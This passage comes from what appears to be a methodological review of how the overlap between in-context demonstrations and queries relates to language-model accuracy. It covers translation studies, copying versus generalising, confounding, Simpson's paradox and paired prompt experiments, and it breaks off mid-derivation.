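Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra vocabulary and conclude that the explanations themselves add no significant benefit. On the fitted line, the extra vocabulary accounts for 1.6 points. The other 2 points are a small difference on a 100-sentence test, so the explanations may have helped slightly or not at all.

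Coverage explains quality less fully than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. Three of the set-ups had no coverage, and without them the correlation drops to 0.76 for translation into Kalamang, though it stays at 0.91 for translation into English. Two prompts with the same coverage, 46.3%, differed in quality by more than 12 points. The better one had about 850 tokens of retrieved sentences, compared with 15,600 for the full collection, so the relevant sentences were probably easier for Gemini to use. The 17 set-ups are also far from independent, because they share much of their material and all use the same test sentences.

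The coverage figures for English are also inconsistent. They include the English words in the book's explanations, but put coverage at 0% for a prompt with about 68,000 tokens of English notes on grammatical features, which must contain common words such as "the". If those notes covered 60% of the English test words, the correlation would fall from 0.93 to about 0.82.

Aycock and colleagues also looked for an effect of prompt length and found none, but they had only three prompts for that comparison.

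### Why the direction of translation might matter

Frontull and Ströhle (2025), in *Compensating for Data with Reasoning*, tested whether better-covered sentences get better translations under a single prompt design, which a correlation across designs does not show. They used Val Badia and Gherdëina, two written forms of Ladin, a Romance language of northern Italy. The two forms together have about 20,000 speakers. Their retriever splits a sentence into fragments of up to seven words and finds up to six translated examples of each fragment.

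Frontull and Ströhle calculated Pearson's correlation between coverage and BLEU over 175 sentences for five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Coverage here means input overlap, the share of the input sentence's words that appear in a retrieved example, excluding names and other words that need no translation. The BLEU scores below are for DeepSeek-R1.

| Direction | Mean coverage (standard deviation) | BLEU without examples | BLEU with retrieved examples | Correlation, five models |
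|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian to Val Badia | 0.70 (0.12) | 6.3 | 14.2 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Italian to Gherdëina | 0.71 (0.11) | 8.8 | 14.6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Val Badia to Gherdëina | 0.85 (0.13) | 13.1 | 28.6 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Gherdëina to Val Badia | 0.83 (0.08) | 10.2 | 26.3 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Val Badia to Italian | 0.88 (0.08) | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Gherdëina to Italian | 0.89 (0.06) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

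Coverage predicts quality when the output is Ladin but hardly at all when it is Italian. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.42 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.53) from Italian to Gherdëina and 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.18) in the opposite direction. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A more likely explanation is what the models already knew. They could write Italian without help, and Ladin is similar enough to Italian that they could often work out what a sentence meant. To write Ladin, they needed word forms that were rare or absent in their training data. Translating from Val Badia to Gherdëina Ladin without examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.1, only slightly above the 12.9 for leaving the text untranslated. An example that contains a word of the input usually also contains its translation, so higher coverage gave the models more of the vocabulary they lacked.

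Nepali, which Gemini already knew to some extent, fits this explanation. Aycock and colleagues got scores of 64.4 to 65.2 into English and 41.8 to 43.2 into Nepali, whatever they put in the prompt. The model's familiarity with a language may matter more than the translation direction.

A narrower range of coverage could also have weakened the correlations into Italian, but it can explain only part of the difference. By the usual formula for range restriction, reducing the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.06 would lower a correlation of 0.42 to about 0.24, which is still well above 0.03. In translation from Gherdëina to Val Badia, the correlations were 0.40 to 0.50, even though coverage had the same standard deviation as from Val Badia to Italian (0.08).

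DeepSeek-R1 had or tied for the highest correlation in each of the four directions into Ladin, and Frontull and Ströhle take this as a sign that reasoning helps a model use the examples. The evidence for this is weak. From Val Badia to Gherdëina, the interval for DeepSeek-R1's correlation (0.41 to 0.63) overlaps with that of the lowest-scoring model (0.32 to 0.56).

One of their examples does show that models can fail to use what a prompt contains. In a separate test, the prompt had no direct translations between two forms of Ladin, Gherdëina and Val Badia, but it linked Gherdëina "suvënz" (often) to Italian "spesso", and "spesso" to Val Badia "gonot". DeepSeek-R1 produced "gonot", but Llama 3.3 identified the Italian meaning and then gave the wrong Val Badia word.

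### Weak correlations for single demonstrations

In *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023) treated each demonstration as one data point. They used GLM-130B, a 2022 model that is now several generations old. For each of the six directions between English, German and Chinese, they sampled 600 demonstrations, put one at a time in the prompt and translated the same 100 sentences with each. Their quality measures included COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation.

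Zhang and colleagues found that similarity to the input had an average Spearman correlation with COMET of 0.11 when they compared the input with the demonstration's source sentence, and 0.14 when they compared it with the demonstration's translation. With BLEU, both averages were 0.14. The COMET correlations for the source sentence ranged from −0.03 to 0.22 across individual translation directions. The length of the demonstration's translation correlated slightly more strongly than similarity did, at 0.17 with COMET and 0.23 with BLEU. They suggest that longer demonstrations give the model more information about the task.

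These results provide little evidence about whether retrieving a close match for each query would help. Each demonstration was used for all 100 sentences, and its similarity score was an average over them. No single sentence can closely resemble 100 varied ones, so the correlation only shows whether demonstrations typical of the test set work better.

The correlations roughly doubled, to between 0.28 and 0.31, when the researchers added demonstrations from a noisy collection of sentence pairs from Wikipedia. For German-to-Chinese translation, the correlation between source similarity and COMET rose from 0.22 to 0.53. The collection includes geographical coordinates and star catalogue numbers, which are nearly identical in both languages and teach a model little about translation. With such entries in the pool, similarity helps to separate useless demonstrations from reasonable ones. There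 was much less to separate when all the demonstrations were of good quality.

### A better average with almost no correlation

More recent work matches demonstrations to individual sentences and still finds almost no correlation. In *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, Arcan (2026) used three models to translate 1,012 English sentences from FLORES, a standard translation test, into five Romance and four Germanic languages. The models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral, and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), were small enough to run on a home computer. Arcan picked the five demonstrations in each prompt either at random, by shared words, or by sentence embeddings.

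The outcome was each sentence's gain in chrF, a version of chrF++ that uses only characters. Across the 18 combinations of model, language family and selection method, the correlation between similarity and gain ranged from −0.023 to +0.025. Even if we count only the 1,012 source sentences as independent observations, the margin of error is about ±0.06, which rules out a correlation as high as those for translation into Ladin.

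Embedding retrieval gave the best average for the two models that benefited from demonstrations. For Mistral on the Romance languages, random demonstrations raised chrF by 3.70 points, shared-word retrieval by 3.80 and embedding retrieval by 3.97. Choosing demonstrations by similarity therefore added at most 0.27 points, about 7% of the largest gain.

Any demonstration may help partly by showing the expected format. In French, random demonstrations raised Mistral's BLEU score from 26.8 to 37.2, but its chrF++ score only from 58.0 to 61.7. This would happen if Mistral had been adding comments to its translations, because surplus text lowers BLEU more than chrF++. Demonstrations on any subject could stop those comments, which would raise the average gain without making it correlate with similarity.

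The remaining 0.27 points can come from similarity and still leave almost no correlation. About 68% of sentences improved with embedding retrieval. If the gains follow a roughly normal distribution around 3.97, their standard deviation is about 8.5 points. Suppose retrieval raises average similarity from 0.3 to 0.6, and each additional 0.10 is worth 0.09 points, which adds up to the observed 0.27. If similarity has a standard deviation of 0.10 among the retrieved sets, the correlation is:

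r = 0.09 ÷ 8.5 = 0.011

Reliably distinguishing a correlation this small from zero would take more than 30,000 independent sentences. The small benefit is visible in the average because low-similarity prompts are compared with high-similarity ones, and individual differences largely cancel out over many sentences. A correlation calculated within one selection method depends only on the smaller differences in similarity among prompts of the same kind.

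Similarity may matter more for some models than for others. Across all nine languages, Qwen gained 0.87 chrF++ points with random demonstrations and 1.27 with embedding retrieval, so nearly a third of the retrieval gain depended on the choice of demonstrations. Llama lost about 0.6 points with every method.

For Mistral, sentence length predicted gain better than similarity did. In translation into the Romance languages with embedding retrieval, the shortest quarter of sentences gained 2.53 points and the longest quarter gained 4.92. Long sentences may also have fewer close matches in the pool. If so, a correlation that doesn't adjust for length could hide a positive effect of similarity.

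### A correlation that shrank as tasks were added

In their robot-control study, Li and colleagues first calculated, for each task, the correlation between similarity and success. They then tested whether the tasks with a higher correlation were also the ones where choosing similar demonstrations beat choosing at random. The correlation in this second test was 0.999 at first, then fell to 0.925 and 0.837 as the researchers added tasks. It changed sign when they looked only at sets of ten demonstrations. These figures compare tasks and do not measure how closely similarity and success are related.

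They withdrew the claim, along with five other early findings, most of which rested on three tasks per condition. With only three observations, two independent, normally distributed quantities have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time. They tested another withdrawn claim, that the type of task explained when similarity worked, on an additional task they had named in advance. That task gave +0.13, while an earlier task of the same type had given −0.14.

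The direct correlations between visual similarity and success ranged from −0.14 to +0.33 over seven tasks. Each has a standard error of about 0.13, and only the highest is more than two standard errors from zero. Selection experiments on 19 tasks gave a similar result with less noise. The choice of demonstrations mattered, but picking the most visually similar ones worked about as well as picking at random. The robot succeeded 55.7% of the time with the five most similar demonstrations, 55.5% with five random ones and 66.4% with the five that had worked best in earlier trials.

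Li and colleagues found a likely reason by mixing the demonstrations of two tasks. All five of the most similar demonstrations came from the right task when the tasks took place in different scenes, but about half came from the wrong one when the tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal. They tested only one robot model, in simulation, so the result doesn't show that text similarity fails in the same way.

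### Entities, programs, labels and worked solutions

Outside translation, researchers more often compare groups or retrieval methods than report a correlation. In entity extraction, where a model finds the names of things such as diseases or companies in a text, *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compares its method's scores on entities seen among the labelled examples and on new ones. On a set of disease names, with two words of context, the method scored 90.6 on seen entities, 64.1 on new entities made of seen tokens, and 76.8 on new entities made of unseen tokens. The three groups ranked in the same order on two other datasets.

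Partial overlap was worse than none. A familiar word may mislead when it is part of an entity in one place but not in another, as with "colon" in "colon cancer" and "the ascending colon". Pearson's and Spearman's correlations would both describe this pattern poorly. But if "seen" refers to the whole pool, a seen entity may not have been in the prompt for its query, so the comparison reflects the pool more than the demonstrations.

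Similarity also seems to work best in combination with variety. *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (2026) ranks demonstrations by a weighted mix of sentence similarity, variety of entity types and variety of sentence structure. The best F1 score was 79.34%, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. F1 combines the share of predicted entities that are correct with the share of true entities that the model finds. More weight on sentence similarity and variety of entity types generally helped, but comparing weights does not show how similarity and accuracy are related from query to query.

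In semantic parsing, the task of turning requests into programs, coverage and accuracy have a correlation of 0.91 across the four retrievers that Qiu and colleagues tested with PaLM on calendar requests. This is a rough calculation from their results, and with only four observations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to almost 1. As with Kalamang, prompts with nearly the same coverage differ greatly in accuracy despite the high coefficient.

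In classification, the correlations that Narnoli and Surdeanu report concern agreement with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can rise without any gain in accuracy.

None of these studies found a clearly negative coefficient. The lowest, −0.14 for one robot task, is only about one standard error below zero. Similarity can still do harm in individual cases. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), which studies prompts with many worked solutions, describes a query about a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and divides it in two, and the model must find the length of the longer part (80² ÷ 100, or 64). The retrieved question was very similar, but its solution broke the problem down differently, and the model tended to reuse those steps and get the answer wrong. A less similar question with the right structure worked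 better. This single case doesn't show how often similarity does harm.

### Comparing the coefficients

A larger coefficient below does not necessarily mean that overlap helps more. Each Kalamang score combines 100 sentences, so most of the variation between individual sentences cancels out, and coverage ranged from 0% to 75%. The Ladin and FLORES correlations include all of the variation between sentences and span a narrower range of overlap.

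| Study | Overlap measure | Outcome | Unit and sample size | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aycock and colleagues, into Kalamang | Share of target words in the prompt | chrF++ | 17 set-ups | 0.92 |
| Aycock and colleagues, into English | Share of target words in the prompt | chrF++ | 17 set-ups | 0.93 |
| Frontull and Ströhle, Italian to Ladin | Share of input words in the examples | BLEU | 175 sentences | 0.24 to 0.42 |
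| Frontull and Ströhle, between forms of Ladin | Share of input words in the examples | BLEU | 175 sentences | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Frontull and Ströhle, Ladin to Italian | Share of input words in the examples | BLEU | 175 sentences | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, clean pool | Embedding similarity | COMET or BLEU | 600 demonstrations | 0.11 to 0.14 (averages) |
| Zhang and colleagues, with noisy examples | Embedding similarity | COMET or BLEU | 600 demonstrations from each pool | 0.28 to 0.31 (averages) |
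| Arcan | Shared words or embedding similarity | Gain in chrF | 1,012 source sentences | −0.023 to +0.025 |
| Li and colleagues, robot control | Visual similarity | Success rate | 60 demonstration sets for each of 7 tasks | −0.14 to +0.33 |
| Narnoli and Surdeanu | Rated relevance of the demonstrations | Agreement with a classifier | 6 datasets | 0.56 to 0.80 |

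## What a positive, negative or zero correlation can and cannot show

Most published correlations between overlap and accuracy are positive or close to zero. The sign alone does not show whether a model is copying from the demonstrations or generalising from them, because both can produce either sign. So can recall from training and learning the format, the other two explanations for why demonstrations help.

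| How the model gets its answers | Positive correlation if | Negative correlation if | Correlation near zero if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | similar queries tend to have the same answer | similar queries tend to need different answers | copied answers are right as often as the model's own |
| Generalising | similar demonstrations show the relevant rule more clearly | similar demonstrations are too alike to show the whole rule | any demonstrations from the pool show the rule |
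| Recall from training | queries with close matches in the pool are also common in the training data | similar demonstrations interfere with recall | recall is equally good at every level of overlap |
| Learning the format | less similar demonstrations have a different format | the most similar demonstrations have an unusual format | all demonstrations have the same format |

### How copying can produce any sign

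Suppose a model copies an answer from a demonstration on some queries and works out its own answer on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Let *c* be the share of queries on which the model copies, *s* how often a copied answer is right, and *b* the model's accuracy when it doesn't copy. If higher overlap raises *c* from *c*₁ to *c*₂ and changes nothing else, accuracy changes by (*c*₂ − *c*₁) × (*s* − *b*). The sign of this change depends only on whether copied answers are right more often than the answers the model gives without copying.

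In the following example, the model copies on 20% of low-overlap queries and 60% of high-overlap ones, and its own answers are right 70% of the time.

| Copied answers that are right | Accuracy at low overlap | Accuracy at high overlap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 82% | +8 points |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 40% | 64% | 52% | −12 points |

In every row, the model copies three times as often at high overlap, yet the correlation is positive in one row, zero in another and negative in the last. If a dataset has 60% of its queries like those in the top row and 40% like those in the bottom row, overall accuracy is 70% at both levels of overlap.

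The formula applies equally well to generalising if *c* is the share of queries on which the model applies a rule from the demonstrations and *s* is how often that rule is the right one. The sign of the correlation therefore can't distinguish the two.

### When a similar problem supplies the wrong method

Similar questions often have the same label, but solving them doesn't always take the same method. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* compared the demonstrations most similar to each query with the least similar ones and with a set chosen without retrieval, and averaged the results over five models. On BANKING77, which sorts bank customers' requests into 77 types, the most similar demonstrations consistently beat the least similar. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, the most similar demonstrations did worse than the alternatives.

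The query about the right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80 shows how this can happen. The retrieved demonstration was about a chain of right-angled triangles, each with a 60-degree angle. In such a triangle, the shortest side is half as long as the longest, so the solution halves 24 to get 12 and then halves 12 to get 6. The query's triangle has no 60-degree angle. A model that halved the side of 80 would answer 40, but the gold answer is 64. Since 40 appears nowhere in the demonstration, a count of copied answers would not detect that the model had copied the halving step.

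To test whether models use the methods they are shown, the study also kept every question and answer in the prompt but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first demonstration. In geometry, this made almost no difference with 16 demonstrations. With 128, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for one model and from 67.0% to 65.8% for a smaller one. Accuracy should fall if the models use the methods, but these drops amount to only about 12 and 6 questions, so chance could explain them.

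Similar demonstrations can also make a model less accurate than it is with no demonstrations. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, retrieved worked solutions from a collection of 114,000 and gave them to five models trained to reason at length. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to models treating a similar question as identical and copying its steps. However, they compared retrieved demonstrations with none, so long worked solutions on any subject might have lowered accuracy similarly.

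In one of Wang and colleagues' examples of copying, the step they present as misapplied is correct. The query is about eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, and the retrieved solution splits the same digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is right because the digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. An odd difference is impossible because the total is even, and a difference of 22 is impossible because four of these digits add up to at least 10 and at most 26.

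In a more convincing case from Wang and colleagues, the model had to find ways to choose chairs in a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides. The demonstration dealt with forbidden *pairs* of neighbours, and the model solved the query as if no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. Wang and colleagues classify this as a failure to transfer the method, but copying the demonstration's constraint would lead to the same mistake.

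Training can make the tendency worse. A model trained on prompts whose demonstrations closely resemble the query doesn't learn to combine parts of several demonstrations, and then does poorly on queries that require this. Levy and colleagues call this "over-copying" and addressed it by using less similar demonstrations during training.

### Why a correlation of zero is ambiguous

A correlation near zero may mean that the model doesn't rely on the overlapping material, that overlap hardly varied (range restriction), or that opposite effects cancelled out.

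Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, found this kind of cancellation when they compared prompts with ten examples to prompts with none. They did not vary overlap, but the same cancellation could occur in a study that did. GPT-5.2 solved 60 types of problem, such as predicting when a cooling object will reach a given temperature. The examples gave only inputs and answers, all generated by the same formula. A classifier sorted the model's written reasoning by whether it derived the answer from a recalled formula, fitted a pattern to the examples, or did some of each.

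| Subject | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with ten examples | Change in points | Answers derived from a recalled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 | 100.0% → 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 | 91.8% → 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% → 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 | 87.8% → 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 | 85.7% → 65.7% |
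| All | 73.2% | 71.8% | −1.4 | |

The examples made GPT-5.2 rely less on recalled formulas in all five subjects, even though the overall change of −1.4 points suggests that they hardly mattered. In one economics problem, it derived the correct value of 1,481.5 without examples, but when given examples it interpolated between two of them and got 1,544.8.

Jang and colleagues attribute the different signs to the method that the examples displaced, which was strong in economics and weak in geoscience. That can't fully explain the geoscience gain. If each method had remained as accurate as it was without examples, the shift between methods would have left geoscience accuracy at about 54%. Most of the gain came with higher accuracy when the model used formulas, which rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. The model had often used the right geoscience formula with the wrong convention for a parameter, and the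 examples probably showed it which convention to use.

### Two examples of confounding

Overlap can also correlate with accuracy even when the model does not use the demonstrations, because a confounder, some other property of the queries, varies with overlap and affects accuracy. Query difficulty is an obvious candidate, since common, simple requests tend to have more close matches in the pool.

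Suppose a researcher tests a model on 1,000 high-overlap and 1,000 low-overlap queries. The model correctly answers 90% of easy queries and 40% of hard ones, regardless of overlap.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries | 720 of 800 right (90%) | 180 of 200 right (90%) |
| Hard queries | 80 of 200 right (40%) | 320 of 800 right (40%) |
| All queries | 800 of 1,000 right (80%) | 500 of 1,000 right (50%) |

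The combined figures differ by 30 points even though overlap has no effect. The correlation is 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.35. More queries would only narrow the interval around the same misleading value.

Difficulty can also give the correlation the opposite sign from the real effect. If the pool consists mostly of hard problems, hard queries find closer matches, so overlap can correlate negatively with accuracy even when high overlap raises accuracy by 10 points for both easy and hard queries.

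| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Easy queries | 180 of 200 right (90%) | 640 of 800 right (80%) |
| Hard queries | 400 of 800 right (50%) | 80 of 200 right (40%) |
| All queries | 580 of 1,000 right (58%) | 720 of 1,000 right (72%) |

In the combined figures, overlap appears to lower accuracy by 14 points, and the correlation is −0.15. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

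In both examples, researchers can correct for difficulty by comparing high and low overlap separately for easy and hard queries, then averaging the two differences. This gives 0 points in the first example and +10 in the second. But the correction is only as good as the measure of difficulty. If the easy and hard labels in the first example were wrong for a random 20% of queries, accuracy among queries labelled easy would be 87% at high overlap and 65% at low overlap. Among those labelled hard, it would be 65% and 43%. The adjustment would therefore still leave 22 of the 30 points.

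Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026) found a probable case of confounding in their results in *GitOfThoughts*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, giving it retrieved worked solutions as examples. The model was more accurate when the retrieved solution came from the same branch of mathematics as the problem, which suggested that a shared subject helped. But when they restricted retrieval to the same subject, accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for unrestricted retrieval and 66.6% with no examples. Close matches usually share a subject anyway, and the restriction ruled out better matches from other subjects.

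### Copied text and accuracy in long prompts

A strong negative relation between copying and accuracy comes from a study of a different kind of overlap. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, compared the model's output with the whole prompt instead of comparing demonstrations with the query. Their prompts contained arithmetic problems whose conditions were scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. They defined the overlap rate as:

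overlap rate = runs of ten tokens in the written reasoning that also occur in the prompt ÷ all runs of ten tokens in the written reasoning

For the longest prompts, they give DeepSeek-V3.2's results separately for problems with 10 steps and with 15 to 20 steps. Adding up the counts gives these totals:

| Overlap rate | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 115 | 55% |
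| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 462 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0 | 0% |

As overlap increases, accuracy first rises by 9 points and then falls to 0%. With each answer placed at the midpoint of its overlap range, the correlation is about −0.21 for all 1,050 answers, but about +0.08 for the 929 (88%) with overlap below 0.4. The negative sign therefore comes from the other 121 answers, and the 0% is based on only 16.

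Harder problems might cause both more copying and more mistakes, so Fang and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of steps. The collapse appeared in every group. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 69% at overlap rates of 0.2 to 0.4, and from 6% to 25% at rates of 0.4 to 0.6, so the number of steps can't explain the pattern.

Even among problems with the same number of steps, differences in how hard the conditions are to find or tell apart may confound the correlation. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a model that can't find what it needs may copy out more of the text. Length is another confounder, because a model that reaches its token limit fails whether or not copying misled it. DeepSeek's reasoning grew from around 21,000 tokens to over 58,000 as the overlap rate rose, and most high-overlap answers from two smaller Qwen models reached the limit. Claude Opus 4.5 also became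 less accurate at higher overlap rates without writing more, so length is not the only cause, but only 6% of its answers had rates of 0.2 or higher.

DeepSeek copied more from the passages needed for the solution, and less from the rest, in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. A single overlap score combines these two kinds of copying, even though they relate to correctness in opposite directions. In five of the six other models, correct answers also had a higher ratio of relevant to irrelevant copying than incorrect ones.

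Fang and colleagues then tried to use this finding in training. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for correct answers averaged 70.2% on five tests with long prompts. Adding a reward for copying relevant passages lowered the average to 61.9%, even though such copying had correlated with correct answers. In a larger model, the extra reward increased copying overall and made the reasoning longer, which may explain the drop. When the researchers also penalised copying of irrelevant text, the 9-billion-parameter model's average rose to 74.8%.

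### Recall of training data as a third explanation

A query worded in a common way is likely to have close matches in the pool. The same or a similar question is also likely to appear many times in the model's training data. Overlap could then correlate with accuracy even if the demonstrations didn't affect the model's answers.

Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, recalled items from public datasets. They gave it the beginning of an item and asked it to complete the text, counting an exact or nearly exact completion as memorised. They tested 200 items from each of four datasets, with 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. With no demonstrations and no mention of the dataset's name, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items. With 200 demonstrations, it reproduced 24% to 75%.

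They then measured GPT-4's accuracy on the datasets' ordinary tasks and correlated it with the share of memorised items. When the completion prompts included labels but no dataset name, the correlation was 1.00 for WNLI, 0.91 for TREC and 0.88 for DBpedia, but −0.30 for RTE. On RTE, GPT-4 reproduced few items, and demonstrations made it less accurate.

These coefficients are weak evidence that recall caused the improvement. Each rests on five observations, one for each number of demonstrations, so the 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.88 runs from about −0.01 to 0.99. Any two quantities that rise with the number of demonstrations would also correlate strongly. A comparison of individual items is more relevant to overlap. GPT-4 was nearly always more accurate on memorised items than on others, even without demonstrations. Recall may have helped with those items, or they may have been easier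 both to complete and to classify. In either case, an analysis of overlap should account for this difference in accuracy.

Using gain as the outcome removes whatever the model can recall without demonstrations, but not the recall that demonstrations trigger, which Golchin and colleagues were looking for.

Later work shows that recall can't explain everything. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested models on random token sequences that could not have been in the training data. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters repeated them with 93% to 100% accuracy. This rules out recall of the sequences but not copying from the prompt. Another test requires something closer to generalising. Each demonstration gives a list of random words followed by the word in a particular position, and the model must pick the word in the same position from a new list. With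 four-word lists, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 88% right for the first position and 99% for the last, but only 40% and 34% for the two in between. Picking a word at random would give 25%.

Training still affected the results. In the repetition test, the Pythia models did worse with rarer tokens. Accuracy had a correlation of about −0.7 with a token's number in the tokeniser's list, where rarer tokens usually have higher numbers. Item frequency is therefore a possible confounder even in a task that needs no knowledge.

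Demonstrations can also interfere with recall. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a model gives to the text of a dataset item, with and without other items from the same dataset placed before it. These items usually raised the probability for datasets the model was not trained on and often lowered it for datasets it was trained on. The share of items whose probability fell separated the two groups of datasets almost perfectly.

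This seems to contradict Golchin and colleagues, who found that demonstrations brought out more memorised text, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of demonstrations. Golchin and colleagues' demonstrations showed GPT-4 how to complete a dataset item, while Zawalski and colleagues only put other items first. Recall from training can therefore shift the effect of demonstrations in either direction. Jang and colleagues' results with scientific formulas show the same for knowledge more general than a memorised sentence.

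### Two inferences from the sign

A negative correlation between overlap and accuracy may be a sign of harmful copying, so it does not show that the model generalises. That conclusion assumes that copying always helps when overlap is high, but a copying model does worse at high overlap whenever similar queries need different answers. A model that ignores the demonstrations can also do worse at high overlap if those queries are harder.

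A negative correlation between overlap and accuracy is evidence against copying only if it remains among equally difficult queries and the errors at high overlap reproduce answers or methods from the prompt no more often than expected by chance. Even then, it isn't evidence that the model generalises. To show that, the examples must improve accuracy on queries whose answers are neither in the prompt nor recalled from training, and by more than learning the format could explain. Such a gain would justify concluding that the model generalises, even without the negative correlation.

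If a model copies from its demonstrations, we would expect a positive correlation on most datasets. We would also expect one if it generalises and similar demonstrations are relevant, so a positive correlation alone does not show that the model copies. Suppose a study would find a positive correlation 80% of the time if the model copied and 70% of the time if it generalised. If we started from even odds, a positive result would raise the probability of copying only from 50% to 53%. A model can also copy and generalise in the same answer, for example when it translates into Ladin by taking single words from several demonstrations and building a new sentence with them.

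How accuracy changes as similarity increases is more informative than the sign of the correlation. Shekar and colleagues varied how closely a retrieved problem resembled the query. Worked solutions raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points when the two problems were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8. Below that level, there was no reliable gain, even when the retrieved problem used the same method with different numbers. A model about 4.5 times as large gained 22.5 to 28.5 points from near-duplicates but still gained nothing from problems that shared only the method. A sudden rise in accuracy when the problems become nearly identical fits copying much better than a gradual rise would.

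Shekar and colleagues conclude that the models were finding answers rather than learning methods. This is reasonable, but a model might also be able to follow a method only when the new problem is almost the same as the example. Ruling this out would require a test in which the near-duplicate stays in the prompt but its answer no longer fits the query. The gain would have to disappear, and the model's errors would have to match the answer shown.

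## Changing the examples to test whether overlap matters

A correlation between overlap and accuracy compares different queries, so any other difference between them can distort it. An experiment can avoid this by giving a model the same query twice, with one change to the demonstrations, and comparing the answers. The query's difficulty, length and frequency in the training data are then the same both times.

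### Comparing two prompts for the same query

Suppose a model answers 280 of 400 queries correctly (70%) with the original prompts and 256 (64%) after the researcher removes the closest demonstrations. Forty answers went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of −0.5 to 12.5 points for the 6-point drop. Comparing the results query by query narrows it to 2.4 to 9.6 points, because the 344 queries with the same result in both conditions add little noise.

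The bootstrap can preserve this pairing by keeping both results for a query together in each resample. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this in an audit of how language models sort political texts into categories. In part of the audit, answers are also grouped by whether they follow the changed information, keep the original category, give some other category, or give no valid category. When the changed information defines the correct answer, accuracy alone would not distinguish the last three groups.

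Comparing results on the same query before and after an edit removes differences between queries, but one edit can still change several things in the prompt. Removing a demonstration shortens the prompt and may remove the only example of a label. The experiment therefore needs a control edit that has the same side effects but not the change being tested. If removing similar demonstrations lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%, and removing equally many distant ones lowered it from 70% to 67%, only 3 of the 6 points would be due to similarity.

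| Change to the demonstrations | Control | What a larger effect than in the control suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the closest ones different labels | Relabel equally many distant ones | The model relies on the labels of similar inputs |
| Remove the closest ones | Remove equally many distant ones with the same labels | The model relies on similar demonstrations |
| Replace a target item from the gold answer | Replace an item that is not in the gold answer | The prompt supplied that item |
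| Reword the problem but keep its solution | Use an unrelated demonstration of similar length | The solution helps even without the shared wording |

### Changing the labels

The most extreme overlap is a demonstration identical to the query. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this by putting the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the correct label or the wrong one. The task was to classify customer reviews as positive or negative. The models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, are now very old.

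| Label on the repeated review | GPT-J gives that label | GPT-NeoX gives that label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The second row is the informative one, because when the label is correct, a model can match it just by classifying the review correctly. There are only two labels, so matching the wrong one 73.9% of the time means an accuracy of 26.1%. Changing one label therefore lowered GPT-J's accuracy by almost 65 points.

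The share of reviews on which GPT-J copies the label, *c*, comes out at the same number. With *b* as its accuracy when it doesn't copy, the two rows give:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *b* = 0.908

*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*) = 0.739

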